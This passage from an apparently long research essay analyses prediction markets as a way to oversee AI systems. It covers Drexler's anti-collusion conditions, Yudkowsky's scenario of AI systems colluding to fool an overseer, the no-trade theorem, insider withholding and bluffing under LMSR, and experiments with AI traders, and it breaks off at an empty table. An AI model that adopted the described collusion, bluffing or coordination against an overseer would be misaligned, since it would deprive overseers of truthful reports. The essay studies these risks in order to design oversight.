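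Colluding traders often profit from a misleading price only if it gets them something outside the market. Suppose they are the only traders in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) and pays out on observed facts. Their total payment depends on the opening and closing prices, and they expect it to be highest when the closing price matches what they believe. They would choose a different closing price only if they gained something elsewhere, such as the overseer's approval of a plan they want carried out. If a judge settles the bets, they can also profit within the market by misleading the judge.

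### Drexler's conditions

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, listed five conditions that make collusion harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) has six, because it treats limits on communication separately:

1. There are many participants, so a conspiracy has to recruit more of them before it can work.
2. The conspiracy fails unless everyone joins. A single participant that reports the error is enough, so the conspirators can't simply settle for a majority.
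3. The participants differ in their training, knowledge and goals. They are then less likely to notice the same opportunity or to want the same thing from it, and some have goals that directly oppose the others'.
4. Communication runs through a few limited channels. A participant that wants to propose a plot may have no way to reach the others, and whoever receives the proposal can report it.
5. Each participant makes one decision and sees little of what the others do. The overseer can run a fixed model afresh on every task, with no memory of earlier ones. This removes the cookie truce, because a participant could neither see a betrayal nor punish it later.
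6. The participants lack shared knowledge of their situation. To join a silent plot, a participant has to believe that the others have spotted it and expect cooperation in return. One that has seen only the material for its own task may not know who else is trading.

Drexler combines these conditions with competition, in which some systems propose answers and others earn rewards by finding faults in them. He argues that developers would want most of this anyway, since rival proposals and varied critics improve the answers. Diversity is probably the weak point, because an overseer who wants the best answers may have only a few leading models to choose from, and it is easy to fill a market with copies of one model. Drexler accepts that an overseer must sometimes count many copies as a single source.

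A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the participants decide independently. Suppose n participants would share a gain of 1,000,000 equally if nobody exposed a false answer, and the overseer pays 100 to anyone who exposes it. Let q be the probability that all the others keep quiet. If a failed conspiracy pays nothing, a participant does better by keeping quiet when

$$q \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{n} > 100.$$

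If each of the others independently keeps quiet with probability 0.9, then q is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. With 20 participants, q is about 0.135 and keeping quiet is worth about 6,750. With 100, q is about 0.00003 and keeping quiet is worth 0.30, so exposing the error pays much better. But if the others all make the same decision, q stays at 0.9 regardless of n, and keeping quiet is worth 9,000 in a group of 100. Adding participants helps the overseer only if their decisions are at least partly independent.

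### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky doubts that very capable systems would keep making decisions independently. He writes in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) that "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI system designes microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that passes its design, which it can do without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains more by passing the design than from anything the overseer can offer.

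Verifying code is one route to such a deal. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version, in which the systems read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a single shared goal that gives each as much as it could have expected from a conflict. Yudkowsky, replying in 2022 to a later version of Drexler's argument, suggested a route that needs no access to code. Each system could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the odds are good enough. In his view, humans cannot join because they cannot predict the systems well enough. He added that an overseer who could predict AI systems that well would not need to play several off against each other, and could just make a deal with one.

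AI systems with unrelated goals can share an interest even though they are rivals, which counters an objection in that discussion that they have no more reason to help each other than to help humans. Suppose two systems each value controlling the future at 1 and anything else at 0, and the overseer will shut both down unless they cooperate. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, compared with 0 if they are shut down. Only goals that are nearly exact opposites remove this common interest, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such a pair with current training methods.

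His argument assumes that the systems care about something beyond their payment, and that the joint plan offers them more of it than the overseer can. It also assumes that they can predict or verify one another well enough for each to expect the others to keep quiet and to share the gains afterwards. If these assumptions hold, the overseer's payment rule is just one of the offers available to the systems, and they can turn it down.

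*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) argues for the same conclusion from less exotic assumptions. It compares the overseer to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other better. If the tribe makes one power an offer, the other hears about it and can make a better one. This is plausible for AI systems that can talk freely, but Drexler's fourth condition is meant to prevent them from doing so.

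The essay also argues that very capable systems could coordinate without communicating. Better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, so such systems would come to reason alike, and each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. This challenges Drexler's conditions more seriously, because an overseer can cut a communication channel but can't stop two systems from both reasoning well. However, two excellent reasoners can still reach different decisions if they have different information and goals, and each still has to be confident that the other will treat their choices as linked.

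Drexler had already considered systems that infer each other's existence from almost no evidence. He argued that such systems would also infer that there are systems unlike themselves, including hostile judges and competitors, and would see that conspiring would be risky. This argument holds only if the overseer has built that variety into the group.

In the 2022 exchange, Drexler said that dismissing a whole family of promising designs takes something like a theorem. He claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. Yudkowsky did not expect to see a proof, and agreed that some possible group of twenty superintelligent systems would contain a defector. He also thought developers might well get weaker systems not to cooperate with each other, but doubted that such systems could protect the world from the stronger ones that would follow.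 Drexler thought they could, by helping to plan and build defences. Drexler seems right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But an overseer needs to know whether its own market resists collusion, and Drexler's conditions include no threshold for judging that.

### Systems trained for the next payment

Christiano thinks collusion is a serious problem for systems that pursue long-term goals, and much less of one for systems whose training rewards each action by its immediate result. Developers train neural networks mainly by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model, each chosen to lower its loss on recent examples. Write f_i for the model in round i, B_i for the situation it faces (which other participants may have influenced), and ℓ for its loss. When the problem is convex, meaning roughly that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, the total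 loss over T rounds satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ell(f_i(B_i),B_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ell(f'(B_i),B_i)+R_T$$

for any fixed alternative model f′, where R_T grows more slowly than T.

Suppose a trader could reduce its loss by 0.2 in every round by correcting a partner's false claim, but stays quiet. An alternative model that makes the corrections would do better by 0.2T over T rounds. That eventually exceeds R_T, so the trader cannot stay quiet indefinitely. Because the comparison uses the situations that actually arose, the alternative model gets full credit for betraying the partner, even if the partner would have retaliated in later rounds. This kind of training therefore does not reward a truce like the one over the cookies.

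This is the same short-sightedness that Hubinger wanted from his trader, and it has similar gaps. One is that real neural networks are not convex. Christiano also notes that training might produce a planner with long-term goals, perhaps because that is the easiest way to do well on many tasks. And if a developer rewards a model once for the result of a long task, the guarantee covers only the task as a whole, so it doesn't rule out truces between steps. Christiano would expect several planners with conflicting long-term goals to end up serving some combination of those goals. Yudkowsky largely agrees with him on this, but they disagree about whether developers can avoid building such planners.

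### Two participants or many

The researcher known as davidad took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed dividing the work of a powerful AI system among separate parts that people can inspect. The name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argued for such "open agencies" over a single opaque agent. In the discussion of his proposal, davidad agreed with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thought this would take careful design and large ensembles. For an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he agreed with Yudkowsky, expecting the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more intelligent. His own design used many separate estimators of the state of the world, partly to make collusion harder. In 2024, after developing the proposal into a research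 programme, davidad called this early draft largely outdated, but his argument about the number of participants does not depend on the rest of the design.

As Hubinger described it, market making has two participants and meets few of Drexler's conditions. M and Adv train together over many rounds, each sees what the other produces, and a developer might well start both from the same model. Their rewards are not opposed either. Suppose the judge will certainly end up at 1. If M always predicts 1, it has no loss and Adv earns nothing. If M alternates between 1 and 0.5, each cycle adds 0.69 to M's loss and 1.0 to Adv's reward, a combined gain of 0.31. M has a reason to alternate only if its goals include Adv's reward, as they might if one network played both roles. In the earlier calculation, a group of two would also be the hardest to break up. Each would get 500,000 if the conspiracy succeeded,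 so at q = 0.9 the overseer would have to offer more than 450,000 for exposing it.

An LMSR with many traders does better, because anyone with enough money can correct the price without the others' consent. In the earlier example with b = 100, an honest trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn 19.3 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If the conspirators push the price back to 0.5, their expected loss under that belief is also 19.3, and the honest trader can correct it again. Each round adds to the honest trader's expected profit at the conspirators' expense, until one side runs out of money.

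Trading undermines some of the other conditions, though. Participants can signal to one another through the public price, and those who trade repeatedly can learn to reward and punish one another. The overseer could prevent most retaliation by using a fresh copy of a model for each trade, but traders could then no longer revise their estimates after seeing what others did, which is part of how a market combines their information. Fresh copies of the same model also add little diversity. An overseer following Drexler would recruit models from different developers, give them different evidence, and keep them from communicating except through the price.

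### What each side expects to see

Both sides would expect two capable systems with shared long-term goals and a private channel to collude, so observing this would do little to settle the disagreement. Observing weaker, isolated systems compete honestly would also do little to settle it, since Yudkowsky allows for that. A better test would plant an error that each participant can find when working alone, make concealing it worth more to the group than the reward for exposing it, and then vary the design and the participants' capability separately.

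Drexler would expect separate training, restricted communication and single-use tasks to keep working as the participants become more capable, and each participant that really differs from the others to make exposure of the planted error more likely. On Yudkowsky's view, these measures would work up to some level of capability and then fail, with systems from different developers all leaving the error unreported without having communicated. He gives no figure for that level, so honest results below it would not count against his view. Results above it would also be hard to interpret, because systems able to coordinate without communicating might recognise the test and expose the error to earn the overseer's trust.

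## The case that rational AI systems would not bet with one another

People who worry about collusion assume that the participants will trade. Economists have an older objection, that rational traders may refuse to bet against each other, however much they know. An overseer could open a market on whether a software change contains a security hole, invite ten AI systems that have analysed it, and see no trades.

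### Why a willing partner is bad news

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both assign a probability of 0.5 to the answer to a question being yes. B then runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A knows that B has run the test, but not how it came out. A offers to sell B, for 0.60, a contract that pays 1 if the answer is yes. A estimates that the contract is worth 0.50, so the sale looks like a profit of 0.10.

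If the test came out negative, B puts the probability at 0.2 and turns the offer down. If it came out positive, B puts it at 0.8 and buys. A therefore sells only when the contract is worth 0.80, and loses an average of 0.20 per sale. Asking 0.70 would cut the loss to 0.10, and asking 0.80 would let A break even but leave B with no expected gain. No price gives both an expected profit, and the same problem arises in reverse if A offers to buy.

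Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this holds for any number of traders, any pattern of private information and any rules of voluntary trade. Their no-trade theorem has four assumptions:

1. The traders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so nobody enjoys gambling for its own sake.
2. The starting allocation is efficient. Before the private information arrives, no bet on the answer would make someone better off and nobody worse off. In particular, nobody has a risk left to hedge.
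3. The traders agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes, and if it were no. Traders with a common prior, who would all give the same probabilities if they had the same information, meet this condition automatically. Traders who disagree about the answer itself can also meet it.
4. When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Traders reach this point if they are all rational and their rationality is itself common knowledge.

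Under these assumptions, private information never leads to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to no trade. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is common knowledge that some trade is acceptable to everyone and that at least one trader strictly gains. Let R be the set of situations in which this is common knowledge. Before anyone received private information, the traders could have signed a contract to carry out the trade if R occurred and to do nothing otherwise. Because R is common knowledge when it occurs, every trader can always tell whether it has occurred. Whatever a trader learns within R, its expected gain is at least zero, so its average gain over all of R is too. Everyone would therefore have accepted the contract in advance, and at least one trader would have expected to gain from it. Because the traders agree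 about the evidence, they could replace this contract, which depends on the evidence, with a plain bet on the answer that is at least as good for everyone. But the starting allocation was efficient, so no such bet can exist.

### Why nobody can expect to win

A shorter argument works when the traders share a prior and only money is at stake. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, writes G_i for trader i's gain. One trader's winnings are another's losses, so the gains add up to zero. Each trader can also secure zero by staying out. If trader i has private information s_i and sees the price p, it will therefore trade only if it expects at least zero:

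$$\sum_i G_i = 0, \qquad E[G_i \mid s_i, p] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Averaging over everything trader i might have seen at that price gives E[G_i | p] ≥ 0. These averages sum to zero across traders, so each must be zero. Because a trader's expected gain is never negative and averages zero, it must be zero whatever the trader has seen. Since no trader expects a profit, risk-averse traders stay out, and risk-neutral ones may trade but have no reason to.

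Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Listeners who know nothing about it decline, since the speaker has worked on the topic. Only listeners with a counterexample in mind accept, and a speaker who realises this withdraws the offer.

### Do the assumptions fit AI systems?

The theorem describes people poorly. They bet for fun or because they overrate their own judgement, and real markets have much more trading than the theorem would allow. AI systems may fit it better. Two copies of one model that receive the same evidence will usually arrive at similar probabilities, so they come close to sharing a common prior. If their estimates differ, each copy has good reason to think the other has evidence it lacks.

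Some indirect evidence suggests that AI traders are less prone to speculation than people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models from early 2025 or before trade a risky asset in a setting where human traders typically produce bubbles and crashes. The models priced the asset near its fundamental value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. But that value was known, so the experiment did not test whether the models would turn down a bet from someone with private information.

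Models from different developers may have different priors, which makes the standard argument much weaker. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) studies traders whose estimates of a contract's value differ even though all the estimates are common knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such disagreement is impossible when traders share a prior. The 2025 paper identifies exactly when it is impossible under any priors, which depends on how well the traders can verify the contract's value. In all other cases, some set of priors allows a trade. Traders can also come to disagree by updating differently. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which two traders with the same tastes and holdings draw different conclusions from public information. One of them then gives up 0.19 units in each of two possible states in return for 0.30 units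 in a third, and both expect to be better off.

Limited reasoning is another way for trade to occur, as an example from Milgrom and Stokey shows. The evidence takes one of five values, with these joint probabilities:

| Evidence | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first trader can tell only whether the value is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. The second can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. They consider an even one-dollar bet, which the first wins if the answer is "yes". Suppose the value is 3. The first trader, knowing it is 3 or 4, gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. The second, knowing it is 2 or 3, gives "no" a probability of 2/3, so both want to bet.

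Thinking one step ahead does not stop the traders from betting. The first trader can work out that the second would favour no whether the value were 3 or 4, so the second's acceptance seems to reveal nothing. But the first trader would refuse the bet at 5, where yes is unlikely. If the second knew that the value was 4 or 5, it would take the first's acceptance to mean 4, where yes has a probability of 0.75, and would refuse. The second therefore accepts only at 2 or 3, so the first can infer that the bet will take effect only at 3, where it is an even gamble. The second can reason in the same way, so neither expects to gain.

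AI systems may not reason about one another deeply enough for this argument to apply. The traders in Galanis's experiment managed only about two levels of such reasoning. When GPT-5.4 and the other newer models failed at the hardest puzzle, they tended to leave the price near 0.5, whereas the earlier models were more often confidently wrong. These markets used a scoring rule that paid traders for information, so the results do not show whether the models would have bet with each other without that payment.

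*Will AI Trade?* (2025) argues more generally that agents with limited computing power may trade where perfectly rational ones would not. But it counts a failure to settle on stable strategies as trade, which is a looser definition than two parties agreeing to a bet. An overseer should not depend on reasoning errors to produce trade, because they make the price less reliable and should become rarer as the systems improve.

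### Why anyone would pay to find out

Milgrom and Stokey also proved that prices can change without any trade, and that in one equilibrium the change reveals everything the traders know between them. This would suit an overseer, who wants only the estimate. But they admit that it raises the questions of how the information gets into the price if nobody trades on it, and why anyone gathers it if they cannot profit from it.

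Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned the second question into a paradox. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of what determines an asset's return, or infer what they can from the price for free. If the price reveals everything the paying traders learned, each of them could stop paying and do just as well, so none of them will pay. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and paying becomes worthwhile for someone as long as the cost is low enough, so the market has no stable outcome.

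Noise resolves the paradox. If the amount of the asset for sale varies at random, traders who see only the price cannot tell whether it rose because of good news or because of short supply. When some traders pay and others do not, the squared correlation between the price and the information for sale is

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n},$$

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of what they can learn divided by the variance of what nobody can know. With n = 1 and ac = 0.1, ρ² is 0.78. Doubling the cost of information lowers it to 0.51. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise hides informed traders better, which attracts more of them, and the two effects cancel exactly. With very little noise, hardly anyone pays for information and trade dries up.

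In an oversight market, c is the computing power and time a participant needs to analyse the question. The paradox matters a great deal if participants have to work out the answer, but little if they already know it.

### The overseer pays

Robin Hanson agrees with the economists that rational traders who have hedged their risks should not want to trade with one another. He says that ordinary betting markets therefore have an "irrational participation problem". His market scoring rules remove this problem by having someone who wants the information pay for it. Chen and Pennock note in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that a market maker that expects to lose money turns trading into a positive-sum game.

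In an LMSR, the traders' gains add up to b(ln p_T − ln p₀), where p₀ and p_T are the opening and closing prices of the true outcome. The expected value of this sum is positive whenever trading makes the price more informative. Tirole's argument depends on the expected gains adding up to zero, so it does not apply here. The traders can all expect a profit because the overseer expects a loss, which the LMSR caps at a fixed amount.

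With b = 100, B can trade on its test result without A taking the other side. After a positive result, B moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and expects to earn 19.3. If A then runs an independent test of the same quality, it will move the price to 0.94 when the results agree and back to 0.5 when they conflict. Before seeing its result, A expects to earn 12.6. The overseer expects to pay the two of them a total of 31.9.

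This also answers Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. In their model, everyone trades at a single price that already reflects what the informed traders know. In an LMSR, B buys at every price between 0.5 and 0.8, so B earns something for its analysis even if the final price reflects everything B knows.

The payment must still cover the cost of the test. If each test costs 15 to run, B will run its test and A will not. To get both, the overseer must raise b to about 119, and it then expects to pay 38 for work that costs 30. Copies of one model can bring the problem back. If ten copies all run B's test and each is equally likely to trade first, each expects to earn only 1.93 at b = 100, far less than the test costs. The overseer could avoid this by assigning the test to one copy.

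Hanson defends subsidies in the essay *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch*. The economist Casey Mulligan had argued that a prediction market needs a second purpose, such as entertainment, to attract people whom informed traders can trade with. Hanson replied that this is true only if the overseer wants answers for free. In his example, market prices favored the prediction that inspectors would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He thinks the people with direct knowledge did not trade because the market offered them too little. Those who did trade relied on clues that were easy to find. An overseer who sets b too low could make the same mistake and get a price that implies high confidence but reflects only superficial analysis.

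An overseer that gives training reward, as in Hubinger's scheme, can create as much of it as it likes, so the rewards need not come from other participants. The marginal value mechanism also draws its rewards from outside the group. The no-trade theorem is therefore an objection to markets in which AI systems bet only against each other, and neither proposal works that way.

### Other reasons to trade

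Noise traders also provide a subsidy, since informed traders profit at their expense. In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) thought that attracting noise traders was the main difficulty for most prediction markets. Bettors liked sports, elections and television contests, but a contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005 did poorly. Few people would bet for fun on whether a software library has a memory error.

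In a simplified version of their model, yes and no are equally likely, informed traders know the answer, uninformed ones buy and sell at random, and a market maker has to break even. The market maker must charge 0.60 for a yes contract if a fifth of the traders are informed, and 0.90 if four fifths are. If all of them are informed, it must charge 1, and nobody can gain by buying. A market made up only of AI systems that know more than the overseer is close to this last case. The overseer could add programs that trade at random, but it would have to cover their losses and their trades would disturb the price, so subsidising the market maker directly is simpler.

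Hedgers accept an expected loss in return for protection. A software company might bet that its own product will fail, so that a failure brings in some money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz judged prediction markets too small for much hedging, and most questions an overseer would ask an AI system do not involve a risk that anyone wants to insure against. An overseer could also train its participants to enjoy risk, but then they would not report their real probabilities under a scoring rule.

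Differing priors are easier to arrange. An overseer could get them by recruiting models from several developers, which it already has reason to do because it makes collusion harder. But differing priors may produce only one round of trading. Once the models have placed all the bets they want on their initial disagreement, the allocation is efficient. If they also agree on how to interpret new evidence, the no-trade theorem applies, and nothing they learn later gives them a reason to bet again.

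## Whether a better-informed participant reveals what it knows

A subsidy gives an informed participant a reason to trade, but not always to trade on everything it knows. Its trades move the price against it and reveal what it has found to the other participants. Either effect can make it profitable to withhold some of its information. This can happen even when the participant acts alone and gains nothing from the price or verdict apart from its trading profit.

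### How much a lone insider holds back

The standard model comes from a 1985 paper by the economist Albert Kyle. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (Friedrich and Teichmann, 2020) sets out the version with one round of trading. An asset's eventual value, z, is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ_z. An insider knows z and orders x units. Noise traders order a random amount y, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_y. The market maker sees only the total, x + y, and fills all of it at a single price equal to its best estimate of z given that total.

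Suppose the market maker adds λ to the price for every unit ordered, so that the price is μ + λ(x + y). The insider expects the noise to average out, which makes its expected profit

$$x\,(z-\mu-\lambda x).$$

The insider maximizes expected profit by ordering x = (z − μ)/(2λ), which moves the expected price halfway from μ to z. An order twice as large would move the expected price to z and leave no profit.

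The market maker knows that the insider trades like this, and λ has to be the right inference from the total order. The best linear estimate sets λ equal to the covariance of z with the total order, divided by the variance of the total order. Writing β for 1/(2λ), this gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_z^2}{\beta^2\sigma_z^2+\sigma_y^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_z}{2\sigma_y},\quad x=\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_z}(z-\mu).$$

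Observing the price then reduces the variance of z by a share λβ, which is exactly one half. In this sense, a lone insider reveals half of its information.

Suppose an overseer wants to know how many hours a software migration will take. The estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise orders have a standard deviation of 10, so λ is 1. An insider who knows that the answer is 120 buys 10 units, expects to pay 110 for each, and earns 100 on average. Adding noise traders would not make the price more accurate, because with twice as much noise, the price moves half as far per unit and the insider orders twice as many units.

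An AI system can learn to hold back in this way just by being trained for profit, without knowing any economics. Friedrich and Teichmann replaced the insider and the market maker with two very small neural networks and trained each in turn against the other. The networks converged to Kyle's solution within about eight rounds of training, even when the insider began by ordering at random.

### Competing insiders

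Suppose N insiders all know z and compete. If the others each order x, one insider's expected profit from ordering x_i is x_i(z − μ − λ[x_i + (N − 1)x]). All of them order the same amount in equilibrium, and setting the slope to zero gives

$$x=\frac{z-\mu}{(N+1)\lambda}.$$

Together they order N times this amount, so the expected price moves N/(N + 1) of the way to the truth. The share of the variance that the price removes is also N/(N + 1). Each insider's purchases raise the price that its rivals pay, and because it ignores their loss, the group buys more than a lone insider would. In the migration example, the results are:

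| Insiders | Share of information revealed | Average profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 67% | 47 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | 6.7 |

This helps an overseer that can run several copies of a model, provided the copies really compete. If they trade as a cartel, they again reveal only half of what they know. The last column also shows a drawback of having more participants. If working out the answer costs each participant 10, four can afford it but nine can't.

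The difference between one insider and two is much larger when they can trade repeatedly. A lone insider releases its information gradually, because moving the price now would reduce the profit on its later trades. Holden and Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that insiders who share the same information compete to use it first, because each can take now any profit that another leaves for later. If two insiders treated every round as the last, the remaining variance would fall to a third after one round, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. Insiders who plan ahead trade more cautiously than that, but with frequent trading nearly all of their information still reaches the price almost immediately.

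Information that only one participant holds is therefore harder to draw out. Human markets seem to have the same weakness. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

### Delay in scoring-rule markets

Kyle's insider holds back because buying one more unit raises the price of every unit in the order. Under the LMSR, a trader pays for each share at the price reached so far, so buying more doesn't make the earlier shares more expensive. A participant with a single trade therefore moves the price all the way to its belief. If nobody else trades, splitting that trade up doesn't change its profit, since only the opening and closing prices matter. Holding back can increase its profit only if someone else trades between its own trades.

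*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies the smallest market of this kind. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and the market closes. Each has private evidence and knows how the two pieces of evidence are related. Bob's only trade and Alice's final trade are honest because neither trader has a later trade in which to profit from misleading the other. The closing price therefore reflects both traders' evidence, and their combined expected profit is fixed. Any profit Bob fails to earn goes to Alice, so her opening trade should leave him as little as possible.

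A participant's best strategy depends on how its evidence relates to the other participants' evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob have each run a separate test for the same fault. Their evidence is conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the fault is present, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Such results partly substitute for each other, so reporting one makes the other less valuable. In the previous section's example, with two tests that were each right 80% of the time, the participant who traded first expected 19.3 and the other only 12.6. Alice therefore does best to report at once. Chen and colleagues proved that immediate honest trading is the only equilibrium in this case, for any finite number of traders and rounds, as long as every result is informative and no two results lead to the same belief.

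Now suppose a security hole exists only if two modules are both flawed, and each is flawed independently with probability 0.5. Alice has inspected one module and Bob the other. Their evidence is complementary, since neither can confirm the hole without the other. The price opens at 0.25. An honest first trader moves it to 0.5 after finding a flaw and to 0 otherwise, and the second trader can then determine whether the hole exists. At b = 100, the first trader's expected profit is 21.6 and the second's is 34.7. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that the second trader earns more because, after an honest first bet, they in effect see both pieces of evidence.

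Alice would rather let Bob trade first. If she leaves the price at 0.25, and Bob knows she always does, he earns 21.6 for his evidence and she earns 34.7 for adding hers. Chen and colleagues proved that honest opening trades are never an equilibrium when the evidence is independent in this way and always matters to the answer. Their two cases do not cover every situation, because two reviewers of one program may have evidence that overlaps on some points and complements on others. An overseer that knows less than the reviewers may be unable to tell which effect is stronger.

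### Bluffing

Alice can also mislead Bob. Suppose her module is sound, so she knows there is no hole. If she trades honestly, she moves the price from 0.25 to 0 and earns 28.8. If she pretends to have found a flaw, she moves the price up to 0.5 and expects to lose 40.5 on that trade. But if Bob has found a flaw in his own module, he will then push the price even higher, and she can profit by bringing it down.

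If Bob trusted Alice completely, he would push the price as close to 1 as he could, and her profit from correcting it would have no fixed limit, so he can't trust her completely. Chen and colleagues worked out an equilibrium for a restricted version of this game, in which Alice either trades honestly or acts as if she had found a flaw. With these probabilities, she bluffs a third of the time when her module is sound. Bob allows for this and stops at 0.75. Half the time he has found a flaw, and Alice earns 138.6 by taking the price from 0.75 to 0, which gives her an expected gain of 69.3. Subtracting the 40.5 leaves 28.8, the same as she gets from honesty, so she is willing to mix the two.

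The closing price is still correct because Alice makes the last trade and makes it honestly. But an overseer that acts on the price before then is harmed. A market with no fixed end has no guaranteed last trade. Chen and colleagues showed that with independent evidence and unlimited rounds, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

Dimitrov and Sami had already proved in 2008 that, under general conditions in a model with two partly informed traders, trading honestly at every step is not an equilibrium under the LMSR. They suggested charging for later trades, according to a University of Michigan report on their work, *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008). The joint paper develops this into a discounted scoring rule, under which later trades earn less. The price then approaches the full-information price exponentially in every equilibrium,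 at a rate that depends on the discount and on how strongly the evidence is complementary.

The discount may have to be large. In the example with two modules, Alice earns 34.7 by waiting and 21.6 by being honest, so the overseer would have to cut the payment for her last trade by about 38% to make waiting no longer worthwhile. The cut would also apply to a participant that traded late because its analysis took a long time.

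Another remedy is for the overseer to risk losing more money. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, found three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for traders to be truthful in scoring-rule markets, and judged them hard to satisfy in practice. They designed markets that need none of these conditions. They proved that the resulting increase in the overseer's maximum loss is the smallest possible.

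The overseer could also collect one sealed report from each participant, which prevents delay and bluffing, but it would then have to combine the reports itself. To do that, it needs to know how much evidence each report is based on. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) describes two forecasters, one who gives rain an 80% chance after studying radar images and another who says 10% after a glance outside. The paper shows how the overseer can find out how much evidence each has, using one or two observations of its own. For yes/no questions like rain, it needs two observations, and it asks each forecaster how likely the two observations are to match. The method assumes that all the evidence consists of independent samples of the same quantity, so it would not cover the two modules. There, the overseer would do better to ask Alice about one module and Bob about the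 other.

### When the price must reach the truth

The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that strategic trading cannot keep the price wrong forever if the contract is separable. A contract is separable unless, for some prior probabilities and some price v, every trader expects it to be worth exactly v whatever that trader has seen, even though its real value may differ.

A contract on whether two settings match is non-separable. Suppose each setting is on or off with equal probability, and Alice and Bob each know one of them. Whatever they see, each gives a match a probability of 0.5, so the price stays at 0.5 even though together they know the answer. An overseer can avoid this by running a separate market on each setting. The contract on whether both modules are flawed is separable, because it pays in only one of the four possible combinations.

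As Galanis restates the theorem, a market with a separable contract and any strictly proper scoring rule combines all the traders' information in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the opening price. In a Nash equilibrium, no trader could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the price settled without reflecting all the traders' information, at least one trader would have evidence for a different estimate and could keep earning money by trading on it.

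The theorem guarantees this only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. It gives no bound on how wrong the price may be after a finite number of rounds, so it is compatible with all the delay and bluffing described above. It also covers only markets in equilibrium, and *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) notes that it was an open question whether perfect Bayesian equilibria, the usual kind for such games, always exist. The theorem also requires fully rational traders. In theory and in experiments with people, Galanis and two co-authors found that traders who dislike unknown odds may fail to pool their information even when the contract is separable.

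### What AI traders did

Galanis built his 1,772 markets to test this theorem. Three traders took turns under the LMSR for three, six or nine rounds in all. Three independent yes/no signals, each equally likely to come out either way, determined the answer. The contract was separable in all four puzzles:

- In the easy puzzle, each trader saw one signal. The answer was yes if at least two signals were yes, and all three were.
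- In the medium puzzle, the answer was yes only if all three signals were yes. One was no, and the trader who saw it could settle the matter alone.
- In the hard puzzle, the rule was the same, but all three signals were yes. The last trader could know this only by working out from the earlier prices what the other two had seen.
- In the very hard puzzle, each trader saw the other two traders' signals but not its own. The answer was yes if exactly two signals were yes. All three were, so the answer was no.

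In the very hard puzzle, every trader sees two yes signals and starts at 0.5. Trader 1 would have moved the price to 0 if it had seen two no signals, so its price of 0.5 shows that signals 2 and 3 are not both no. If signal 3 were no, trader 2 would therefore know that signal 2 is yes, and because it also sees that signal 1 is yes, it would have moved the price to 1. Trader 3 also sees that signal 1 is yes, so when trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5, trader 3 can conclude that its own signal is yes and should take the price to 0.

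The main experiment, with the eight mostly small models, took place in January 2026. In April Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns give the share of markets that closed within 0.1 of the truth, and the January figures there cover only the four teams that scored highest on a general capability index:

| Puzzle | Median price of the correct answer, January | Close to the truth, four strongest January teams | Close to the truth, April teams |
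|---|---|---|---|
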